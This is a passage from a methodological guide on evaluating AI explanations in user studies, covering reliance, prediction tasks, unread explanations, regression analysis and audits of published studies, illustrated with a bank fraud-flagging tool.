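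The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read an argument for the answer that a second model had written afterwards, and the fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False-trust rate | Correct judgments |
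|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Arguments on both sides produced the lowest false-trust rate and the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. The paper's introduction also states that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust, but its results show the highest rate in the group that saw only the answer. One-sided arguments led people to accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those accepted. Full traces hardly changed acceptance of wrong answers.

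People told right answers from wrong ones equally well whether they saw arguments on both sides or full traces. In both groups, the acceptance rate was 21 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 6 points when people saw the answer alone. The paper nevertheless describes arguments on both sides as the only format that really helped people tell the difference. People who saw traces were more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, and the bank might prefer that if missing a fraud costs it far more than blocking a legitimate transfer.

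The differences are also small for a study of this size. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 7-point advantage of two-sided arguments over the answer alone is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The format deserves a larger trial that includes people who know the subject, because counterarguments may lead people who are right to doubt themselves. Participants who said they already knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly when they saw only the model's answer and 61.5% when they read both sides. These figures are especially uncertain because the study was designed to avoid such participants.

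Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the full trace in only 57%. Yet the second model, which wrote the argument, had no part in producing the answer. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. But they judged more cases correctly when they found it unhelpful (67%, versus 56%), because unhelpful traces mostly accompanied wrong answers.

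### Explanations that disclose an answer's weaknesses

Truthful explanations had a larger effect in a study of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one of higher quality, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pairs with explanations and chose again. An explanation might list the passages supporting a good answer, or disclose that a weaker answer had no traceable source or left out important aspects of the topic.

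Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 of 300 with explanations that accurately described each answer's quality. Their comments suggest they often preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical.

Three features of Łajewska and Balog's design limit the result. Six workers completed every set of questions and so supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Everyone saw the explanations second, and people who get the same question again after reading a warning may feel they should change their answer. The workers also only stated which answer they trusted and were not asked to use either one, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have improved a decision.

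### Prediction tasks and partial credit

Records of reliance can't show what users understand. A reviewer who ignores every flag below €500 might reject most wrong flags without knowing how the tool works. Researchers often test understanding directly with a prediction task, in which people see an input and predict the system's output. The inputs should be new and shown without explanations, because an explanation may reveal the output.

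A prediction task can't separate good explanations from bad ones if nearly everyone gets it wrong (a floor effect) or right (a ceiling effect). If the fraud tool flags two of every 100 transfers, a reviewer who always predicts "no flag" will be right 98% of the time without understanding the tool. The bank could avoid this ceiling by testing reviewers on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transfers.

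When a system has many possible outputs, floor effects are more likely. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, had 86 people watch an AI play a game similar to tic-tac-toe on a board of 36 squares and predict four of its moves. Ten people got the first move right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. Scored this way, the predictions did not differ significantly between groups given different explanations.

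Koujalgi and colleagues propose giving partial credit. Their measure, loss in value, compares how highly the system rated two options:

loss in value = system's value for the option it chose − system's value for the option the user predicted

In the game, an option's value was the AI's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. Suppose the fraud tool could block a transfer, hold it for a phone call or release it, gave these options values of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.10, and blocked the transfer. A reviewer who predicted a hold has a loss of 0.02, while one who predicted a release has a loss of 0.52. Both predictions would count as wrong under ordinary scoring, although the first reviewer understands the tool much better.

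Hamid, Dodge and colleagues used the measure in *Loss in Value* to compare two versions of an explanation. Each of their 69 participants made 17 predictions in a similar game. The versions differed visibly on one move under ordinary scoring and on six under loss in value. The newer version listed the AI's five highest-rated options for its previous move. This list was a good guide on three of the six moves. On the other three, the game had just changed course, and people who relied on the outdated list made worse predictions. The measure helped the researchers find this fault in the explanation, but they picked the six moves by looking at graphs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

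Partial credit doesn't always solve the problem. When Koujalgi and colleagues graded predictions by how highly the AI had ranked the chosen squares, scores on two of the four went from near the minimum to near the maximum. Loss in value has a related weakness. If the system rates all its options about equally, any guess will have a small loss, so researchers should report the average loss from random guessing alongside participants' results.

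### Why prediction tasks and preferences can mislead

People who can predict what a system will do may still use it badly. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same kinds of explanation in a prediction task and in real decisions. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

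In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 people made their own decisions, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendations and its explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real decisions: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
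| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task results did not indicate that people would catch more of the AI's errors with similar meals than with ingredient lists. They also failed to predict which explanation people would prefer, since 62% preferred similar meals in the prediction task but 63% preferred ingredient lists when making real decisions. Preference did not identify the more useful explanation either, because people making decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists but missed more errors with them. A study that compared explanations only with no explanation would have missed this difference, finding just that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%.

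Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanations to predict what the AI will decide, but can make their own decisions without reading them. A small follow-up is consistent with this. When 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

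The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but they tested only two kinds of explanation on one topic. Prediction tasks are still useful for testing whether attentive people can learn from an explanation how a system behaves, even if most users are less attentive. But researchers who want to draw conclusions about decisions have to observe people making them.

### A false sense of the system's competence

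Explanations can also give people a less accurate idea of what a system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied AI systems that answer questions about pictures. They chose items that the system got right when given the picture in colour and wrong when given it in greyscale. For half the items, they secretly gave the system the greyscale version, while participants saw the picture in colour. Half of the 160 participants saw only the system's answers, and the other half also saw explanations.

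Participants who read the explanations gave the greyscale systems higher ratings for every ability, although the researchers had expected the explanations to expose the defect. Even the average rating for recognising colours rose, from about 1.7 to 2.2 out of five. The explanations often mentioned colours the system could not have seen. One system answered that it was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry." It had probably guessed that trees are green. A participant who believed this explanation had a sensible reason to think the system could see colour, so the unfaithful explanation was at fault, not careless reading.

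"Illusion of competence" is a strong name for this effect. For the greyscale systems, explanations raised the average overall competence rating only from about 1.7 to 2.0 out of five, and participants still rated colour recognition lower on average than shape or material recognition. Participants could see that the answers were wrong. The effect could be larger where users can't check the answers, but this experiment didn't test that.

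Explanations can also raise people's confidence in their own decisions without making those decisions more accurate. In another of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Accuracy was 37.0% before they saw the AI's answer, 49.8% after they saw it and 48.8% after they read or viewed an explanation. Average confidence barely changed at the second stage, from 3.66 to 3.61 out of five, but rose to 3.81 at the third. Researchers who used confidence as a sign of understanding would have counted this as a success.

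### Whether users read the explanations

All of these measures assume that users read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* started from the same assumption, then tested it by hiding an instruction in one explanation. Participants were using AI advice to predict which university students would drop out, and the hidden text told them to choose the plainly wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow the instruction. The study's 283 participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

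The 87% probably overstates how often people ignore explanations. The instruction appeared in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. People spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's advice to 72.3% after it, so they weren't simply careless.

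When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Spending longer reading didn't clearly improve these choices. With a paragraph of explanation, participants took about four times as long to decide as with none, and were more likely to switch. But the paragraphs hardly helped those with no experience of AI tell good advice from bad, as 77% switched when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

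In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to record where 16 hospital staff looked while deciding whether to accept an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person judged six suggestions with explanations and six without. A typical explanation was a few words, such as "reduction of overstaffing." Three people missed the explanations entirely. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. On average, participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 of the six without.

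Rollwagen and colleagues think people used the explanations as reassurance and checked the plan less. That is possible, but the measured area contained the suggestions as well as the explanations, and any added text would draw some attention away from the plan. The number of accepted suggestions doesn't measure whether people chose better ones. To find out, the researchers would have needed to include some clearly wrong suggestions. Participants were also thinking aloud, so they may have read more than they would on a normal working day.

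### How an unread explanation produces a null result

Unread explanations shrink the measured effect, as in the example of laboratory A, and can make it too small to detect. Suppose a good explanation lowers acceptance of wrong flags from 70% to 40% among reviewers who read it. If only one reviewer in four reads it, the difference between the groups falls from 30 percentage points to 7.5.

If each reviewer judges one wrong flag, the bank needs about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the larger difference, and about 620 per group for the smaller one. A study with 40 per group would probably find no significant effect, even though the explanation works well for people who read it. The bank might then pay for better explanations when it needed to make the existing ones easier to notice.

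Researchers can check whether users read an explanation by making them click to open it, timing them, or asking afterwards what it contained. Each method has drawbacks. For example, requiring a click may make people read less, and people who expect questions will read more carefully than usual. One solution is to question a separate group, so that the main group behaves naturally.

Comparing readers with non-readers can also mislead, because people who open explanations may be more careful and might have caught more wrong flags anyway. It is safer to compare everyone who was offered explanations with everyone who wasn't, and divide the difference by the share who read them. In the example, 7.5 / 0.25 = 30 points, which is the true effect on readers. This works only if an unread explanation has no effect. If the presence of text makes non-readers more trusting, as the studies of placebic explanations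 suggest it might, the estimate will be wrong.

### Whether good outcomes can replace a measure of goodness

A designer might argue that a separate measure of goodness is unnecessary, because the better explanation is the one that helps reviewers make better decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) formalize this idea in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They value an explanation by how much it could improve, or does improve, a specified decision, and they distinguish three quantities.

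- The theoretical value is the most that any user could gain from the available information. If blocking every flagged transfer gives 80 correct decisions in 100, and an ideal reviewer who made perfect use of everything on the screen would get 95, the theoretical value is 15.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that gain which people's own judgment doesn't already supply. If an ideal reviewer who knew only what the bank's staff had decided without explanations could get 85 right, 10 correct decisions remain to be gained.
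- The behavioural value is the measured effect on real users. If they make 76 correct decisions without explanations and 84 with them, it is 8.

The first two quantities help researchers interpret a null result. If even an ideal reviewer could get only 81 right, no explanation could help much, and the study should have used a different task. Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated from the input and the output adds nothing for an ideal user who already has both. Explanations are useful only because real people can't extract everything from the data themselves, so an explanation's value depends partly on who the users are.

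The behavioural value is the right measure for choosing between two finished designs, because the bank can adopt the version that works better without knowing why. But the same result does not show that the explanations are good.

An explanation can improve decisions for reasons unrelated to its quality. Suppose an irritating explanation makes reviewers accept 60% of a tool's flags instead of 90%, whether the flags are right or wrong. If 80% of the flags are right, the share of correct decisions falls from 74% to 56%. If only 30% are right, the share of correct decisions rises from 34% to 46%. The explanation is equally bad in both cases, but it would appear to be good when used with the less accurate tool.

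In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people whether an AI's answers to reading comprehension questions were right. Half of the answers were wrong. People who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to judge less accurately. One automatic method of highlighting words in the text got the lowest ratings for quality, helpfulness, satisfaction and trust, but the group that saw it had the highest average accuracy. The differences in accuracy between explanation types weren't significant, so the method may have had no real advantage. Pafla and colleagues point out that distrust was useful when half the answers were wrong. They also describe the dilemma that a helpful explanation of a wrong answer can make people's judgments worse.

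Good explanations can still lead to poor outcomes if nobody reads them or users have no time to act on them. Outcomes depend on the explanation, the system, the task and the users together, so researchers can't tell from outcomes which was responsible.

Researchers reason in a circle when they use outcomes to decide which explanations are good and then report that good explanations improve outcomes. Suppose ten reviewers judge each of 100 flags, and every reviewer is right 80% of the time whatever the explanation says. By chance, some flags will get ten correct decisions and others only six. If the bank labels the explanations for the best-judged half "good" and the rest "bad", this sorting alone will produce accuracy of about 90% with "good" explanations and 70% with "bad" ones.

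Testing the same explanations on new reviewers would expose the mistake, because both halves would then score about 80%. If a difference persisted, the bank would know that something about those cases reliably helped, perhaps because the explanations were short or the flags were easy to judge. To find out whether the explanations' quality was responsible, the bank would need a measure of goodness that didn't use the reviewers' decisions.

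Guo and colleagues offer one such measure. They calculate how much an ideal user could gain from the explanation alone, using past cases with known outcomes and no human participants. In an example with chest X-rays, showing similar past cases offered a larger potential gain than showing feature scores from LIME or SHAP. The calculation isn't circular, but it measures how informative an explanation is about the world, not how faithful it is to the system's reasoning. The explanation "The receiving account is one day old" would score well even if the tool had flagged the transfer for its time of day, because new accounts often indicate fraud.

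## Analysing the results and auditing a published study

Researchers can estimate the effects of explanation presence and explanation goodness in one regression if they have independent ratings of their explanations and a record of each decision. This model can also help readers identify what a published study has left out.

### A regression for presence and goodness

Suppose each row of the bank's data is one reviewer's decision about one flag. The model is:

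acceptance = a + b₁ × presence + b₂ × quality + b₃ × right + b₄ × (quality × right) + reviewer effect + item effect + remaining error

- Presence is 1 if the reviewer saw an explanation and 0 otherwise.
- Quality is the explanation's rating by independent judges, minus the average rating of all explanations in the study. If the average is 3.4, an explanation rated 4.4 has a quality of +1. Where there was no explanation, quality is 0.
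- Right is 1 if the flagged transfer really was fraudulent and 0 otherwise.

Subtracting the average matters because b₁ would otherwise describe the effect of showing an explanation rated 0, a rating that doesn't exist on a five-point scale.

Here are some invented results, in percentage points.

| Coefficient | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a | 60 | Reviewers who see no explanation accept 60% of wrong flags. |
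| b₁ | +6 | An explanation of average quality raises acceptance by 6 points. |
| b₂ | −10 | On wrong flags, each extra point of quality lowers acceptance by 10 points. |
| b₃ | +22 | Without explanations, reviewers accept right flags 22 points more often than wrong ones. |
| b₄ | +15 | The effect of quality is 15 points higher on right flags, so an extra point raises acceptance by 5. |

Adding up the coefficients gives a prediction for each situation. The last row assumes that 80 of every 100 flags are right.

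| | No explanation | Quality −1 | Quality 0 | Quality +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted | 82% | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| Wrong flags accepted | 60% | 76% | 66% | 56% |
| Correct decisions per 100 flags | 74 | 71 | 77 | 83 |

A presence-only analysis would show that explanations raise acceptance by 6 points. A model that included quality but not its interaction with whether the flag was right would estimate that better explanations raise acceptance by only 2 points, because it would average a 10-point drop on wrong flags with a 5-point rise on the far more common right ones. The bank might then give up on improving its explanations, although better ones would prevent many mistakes.

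The coefficient b₁ compares an average explanation with none, so it includes the effect of the explanation's content as well as its mere presence. To isolate the effect of mere presence, the bank needs placebic texts with their own indicator. The model also assumes that an average explanation raises acceptance equally on right and wrong flags. With enough wrong flags, the bank can test this assumption by adding an interaction between presence and whether the flag is right.

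The coefficients for quality measure causal effects only if the bank assigned good and bad explanations to flags at random. Otherwise, the best explanations may accompany the most obvious frauds.

For yes-or-no decisions, statistical software usually fits such a model to the logarithm of the odds, so researchers should convert the results back to percentages before interpreting them. Trust can replace acceptance as the outcome if users rate it after every output. If they rate it only once, at the end, each person contributes a single row of data, and the model can no longer include the terms for rightness.

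Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, used a model of this kind to study how well people tell human writing from AI writing. Readers saw hints about what to look for but no verdict, so the model had a term for whether the text's author was human or AI instead of one for whether the system was right. Data from an earlier stage of the project show why such a term is needed. With hints from leading language models, readers were right 51.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But they correctly identified 61.2% of the human texts and only 41.2% of the AI texts, and the hints tended to list signs of human authorship regardless of who wrote the text.

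### Ratings that participants give afterwards

Many studies have no independent judges and measure the quality of explanations by the participants' own ratings. Participants give these ratings after working with the system, so any trust they have developed in it may inflate their ratings.

Suppose two groups of reviewers get equally good explanations, but one group has a friendlier screen design, which raises trust by 0.6 points. Within each group, trust has a standard deviation of 1. Each extra point of trust raises a reviewer's rating of the explanations by half a point, and other differences between reviewers add variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The group with the friendlier screen will then rate its explanations 0.3 points higher on average. Researchers who regress trust on the screen design and these ratings would attribute only 0.3 points of the effect to the design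 and the other 0.3 to the ratings. They would conclude that half the effect came from better explanations, although the explanations were equally good. Adjusting for ratings by independent judges instead would leave the estimate at 0.6, because those ratings would not differ between the groups.

The same problem affects mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. Truss and colleagues reported that written texts raised trust partly by raising participants' self-rated understanding. Their experiment supports the overall gain in trust, but it can't establish that understanding caused part of that gain, since higher trust might have raised the ratings of understanding. They acknowledge that they neither manipulated understanding nor tested it objectively.

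Researchers can avoid the problem by taking quality ratings from judges, or from a separate group of people who don't report their trust. Participants' satisfaction is still worth reporting, but only as an outcome. In Shu and colleagues' main experiment, explanations trained to help people decide correctly led to 63.8% accuracy, over 8 percentage points more than explanations trained to match people's preferences.

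### Too few explanations

A study that shows people six explanations has tested only those six, even if its title names the method that produced them. Another six from the same method might be clearer or more misleading. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that results from experiments using words, pictures or other materials generalise to new materials only if the analysis treats the materials as a sample, as it does the participants, and that recruiting more people doesn't solve the problem.

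The regression includes reviewer and item effects, which statisticians call random effects. The reviewer effect accounts for some people accepting more flags than others, and the item effect accounts for some explanations working better or worse than their rated quality would predict.

Suppose two groups of n people each see m explanations from a different method and rate their trust after each one. The standard error of the difference between the methods is:

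SE = √(2 × (variance between people / n + variance between explanations / m + remaining variance / (n × m)))

If the three standard deviations are 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0 points, the results are as follows.

| People per group | Explanations per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 0.34 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.19 |

Increasing the number of participants a hundredfold improves precision less than increasing the number of explanations tenfold. If an analysis of the largest study left out the item effect, it would give a standard error of about 0.02. A difference of 0.2 points would then look certain, though it could easily reverse with six new explanations.

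Some studies already include both effects. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) did so for 48 questions, of which each participant answered three. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) did so for the items in its test of understanding, with just over 50 people in each of six conditions.

A small set of explanations can still provide some evidence. Truss and colleagues tested only seven graphics, but the texts helped with all seven. If each text were as likely to do harm as good, the chance that all seven would help or all seven would harm is 1 in 64. A second sample of 63 people, who read texts by GPT-4o, also supported the main result. These results make it likely that such texts usually help, but they are weaker evidence of how much a new text would help.

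### Audit of the loan-approval study

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (October 2025) concludes that interactive and contextual explanations significantly increase trust. Participants reviewed loan applications with two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Each person got one kind of explanation or none, then filled in questionnaires about trust and "explainability".

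| Average rating (1 to 5) | No explanation | Feature importance | Contextual | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.98 | 3.51 | 3.87 | 4.22 |
| "Explainability" | 2.81 | 3.42 | 3.76 | 4.15 |

An audit should start with the sample. The study had 15 participants, or about four per group, while Rong and colleagues found that studies of this design usually have at least 30 or so participants. The paper states that 15 people were enough to detect a medium-sized effect at a significance level of .01, but by the standard calculation, a comparison of four groups would need about 250.

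The reported significance is also doubtful. The paper gives p < .05 for the differences in trust, but its averages and standard deviations imply a p of about .1 with one score per person. Treating each person's ratings of the two AI systems as if they came from different people would bring p below .01, which may be how the result became significant. The paper also compares novices with experts, but its three levels of expertise and four conditions split the participants into 12 groups, with little more than one person in each.

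The study measured explanation quality with the "explainability" statements, which come from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and so record users' feelings after the task. People who saw no explanation also answered them, giving an average of 2.81 to statements such as "This explanation... has sufficient detail". They were presumably rating the tool in general. Across the four conditions, the averages for trust and explainability have a correlation of 0.999, so the two questionnaires may well have measured the same overall impression.

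The trust questionnaire also includes statements that don't measure trust, namely that the tool works quickly and that the participant likes using it. Stumpf, Teso and Daly warn that the source of most of the trust questionnaire's statements, another questionnaire, tends to include concepts other than trust (*Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre).

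In the study, a small group of people who could question the system reported more trust than a small group who saw no explanation. The difference was 1.24 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.2. The study does not show that better explanations caused this difference, because the interactive version also gave people more to read and do. They might have reported just as much trust with a chat window that returned empty answers.

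Independent ratings of every explanation would help decide this, if quality varied within each condition. If trust rose with quality among people who all had interactive explanations, interactivity alone could not account for the rise. The author already has the data to check whether the added trust was warranted. The website logged every decision, but the published results cover only the questionnaires. It would be especially informative to report how often participants accepted the less accurate system's wrong recommendations, because they reportedly accepted that system more readily when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. The paper describes its results as exploratory, which is more accurate than the way its conclusion presents them.

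### Audit of the contrastive-explanation study

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, from February 2026, is a much stronger study. It randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and analysed data from 104 people, about 35 per group. Participants read six short scenarios about the pancake robot and the search-and-rescue drone.

| Result | What follows | What does not follow |
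|---|---|---|
| Median trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot (p = .009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = .042). | These contrastive texts probably earned more trust than these full texts. | That contrast was the reason. The contrastive texts were also shorter. |
| Ratings of "explanation quality" did not differ significantly in any scenario. | The study did not detect a difference in users' satisfaction. | That the two kinds were equally good. |
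| Neither kind raised trust significantly compared with no explanation. | Any benefit was too small or too uncertain to detect. | That explaining what an agent does can't raise trust. |
| In two scenarios, people with full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people with none. | Those two texts probably did some harm. | That full explanations generally do harm. |

The quality ratings again come from the satisfaction scale, which can miss errors in an explanation. In two of the three drone scenarios, the drone is delivering supplies, but the printed full explanation names the wrong task ("I have a task to guide the first responder"). The contrastive explanations omit this sentence, but participants rated the two kinds similarly in both scenarios (p = .81 and .68). The lower trust in the drone with full explanations could therefore partly reflect an error in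 the texts that the quality ratings did not detect.

The procedure also affects the results. After each scenario, people who received explanations answered nine questions about the explanation before rating their trust, while people without explanations skipped these questions. The two groups therefore differed both in whether they received explanations and in whether they answered 54 extra questions. Being asked repeatedly whether an explanation is complete may make anyone more critical.

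The author also removed 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks, because their answers to a short and a long measure of trust were inconsistent. But even careful answers to the two measures need not agree. Someone might strongly trust a robot to make pancakes and still disagree that it will "be correct all the time". Removing people because of their answers on the main outcome can also undo the balance that random assignment created, so readers need to see the results for all 131 as well.

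Independent judges who did not know the hypothesis could decide the main question by checking and rating the 12 texts. If they rated the contrastive texts higher, goodness would be a plausible cause of the extra trust. If they rated the two kinds equally, even after the errors were corrected, the next step would be to test length, using full explanations cut to the same number of words. Testing whether the extra trust was appropriate would require some scenarios in which the systems made mistakes, because they always behaved sensibly in this study.

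### How much rigor is necessary

Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems*, argue that standards for evaluation can be too strict, even though each of these faults seems to call for more participants, conditions and measures. In their view, testing a prototype should not require a long series of large, complex experiments, and some constraints of laboratory research are inappropriate for evaluating systems in which people and AI work together.

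Several of the same researchers make a fuller case in a conference paper, *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2022). They report a US official's view that the military had lost enthusiasm for experiments because they cost too much and produced data that were already out of date. They recommend small studies that each test a particular hypothesis, with experienced operators doing realistic work. In their example, eighteen operators tried a redesigned workstation for radar aircraft crews. They had used the new version for about five hours and the old one for hundreds, yet their results were notably better than archived results for the old one. Hoffman (2022) also advises researchers to "avoid trying to measure everything".

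The workstation study is convincing because the operators' lack of practice should have counted against the new design. But the redesign responded to 40 separate problems, and the comparison can't show which changes helped. The comparison was enough to decide whether to adopt the workstation, but a researcher making claims about explanations needs to know whether one particular change improves performance.

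The paper also suggests that something is very wrong with the design if ten people show no clear gain, but that depends on what counts as clear. Suppose a tool improves performance by half a standard deviation, and ten people work both with it and without it. Their average will be higher with the tool in about 94% of such studies, but the difference will be statistically significant in only about 29%. Ten people are enough to reveal a useless tool, but not to show that two kinds of explanation work equally well.

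*Rigor in AI* (2025) argues that the usual idea of rigor in AI research is too narrow and contributes to unsubstantiated claims about AI systems. The Dagstuhl participants noted that researchers had tried to replicate few studies of explanations. One participant had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications. The participants want reusable experimental designs and a technical check of the explanations before any user study.

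The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the most important checks here take little time. Anyone comparing the drone's explanations with the scenarios could have found the wrong task in a few minutes. Two judges can rate 60 explanations in about an hour each. Large samples and extra conditions do cost money, and how much of this a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. A team deciding whether to launch a feature can follow Klein and colleagues, but one that wants to publish a claim about good explanations has to measure goodness, however small its budget.

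### A smallest acceptable design

The Dagstuhl participants sketched an intensive care experiment that is a good starting point. Nurses choose which patient gets the only free bed, first alone and then with an AI system's ranking. Some also see one of two kinds of explanation. The AI is right 80% of the time, because a lower rate might turn the nurses against it. The researchers report results separately for its right and wrong recommendations. The plan has no group that receives placebic explanations. It also adds up to six questionnaires at the end, which is hard to reconcile with Hoffman's advice.

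A small team at the bank could adapt the design as follows.

1. Choose 60 past flags, 48 right and 12 wrong, and collect the tool's real explanation for each.
2. Test whether the explanations are faithful, and have two outside judges rate them without knowing which flags are right.
3. Write a placebic text for each flag, so that it has three versions: real explanation, placebic text and no text.
4. Recruit 60 reviewers. Each judges all 60 flags once, in random order, seeing 20 in each version. Rotate the versions so that every flag appears in each one equally often, and every reviewer sees four wrong flags in each.
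5. Record whether each reviewer accepts each flag, and fit the regression with a separate indicator for placebic text.

At one minute per flag, this takes each reviewer an hour. It produces 240 decisions about wrong flags in each version. Allowing for differences between reviewers and texts, that should be enough to detect a change of about 15 percentage points in how often people accept wrong flags, but not to detect small effects or show that the versions are equivalent. Only 12 explanations appear beside wrong flags, so the team should describe its estimates for them as preliminary.

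The design measures reliance and leaves out the trust questionnaire, because a reviewer who has seen all three versions can't say which one shaped their trust. An empty text may also make a reviewer skip the next real one. The team can check for this by testing whether real explanations have less effect later in the session. A team that has to report trust needs separate groups of about 140 people each to detect a difference of 0.4 points when the standard deviation is 1.2. If that is too expensive, the team can run a presence-only comparison and limit its claims to what that comparison supports.

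### What to report

A published study should allow readers to repeat the audits above without writing to the authors. At a minimum, it should include:

- every explanation shown, including placebic ones, with the output it accompanied and whether that output was right
- who rated the explanations, when, with what agreement, and how many passed the test of faithfulness
- the number of people assigned to each condition, the number analysed, the reason for each exclusion, and the main result with nobody excluded
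- acceptance of right and wrong outputs in each condition, as counts as well as percentages
- the exact wording and order of the questions about trust and satisfaction, and which groups answered them
- the full regression formula, including its random effects, with a confidence interval for every coefficient
- which analyses the researchers planned before they saw the data.
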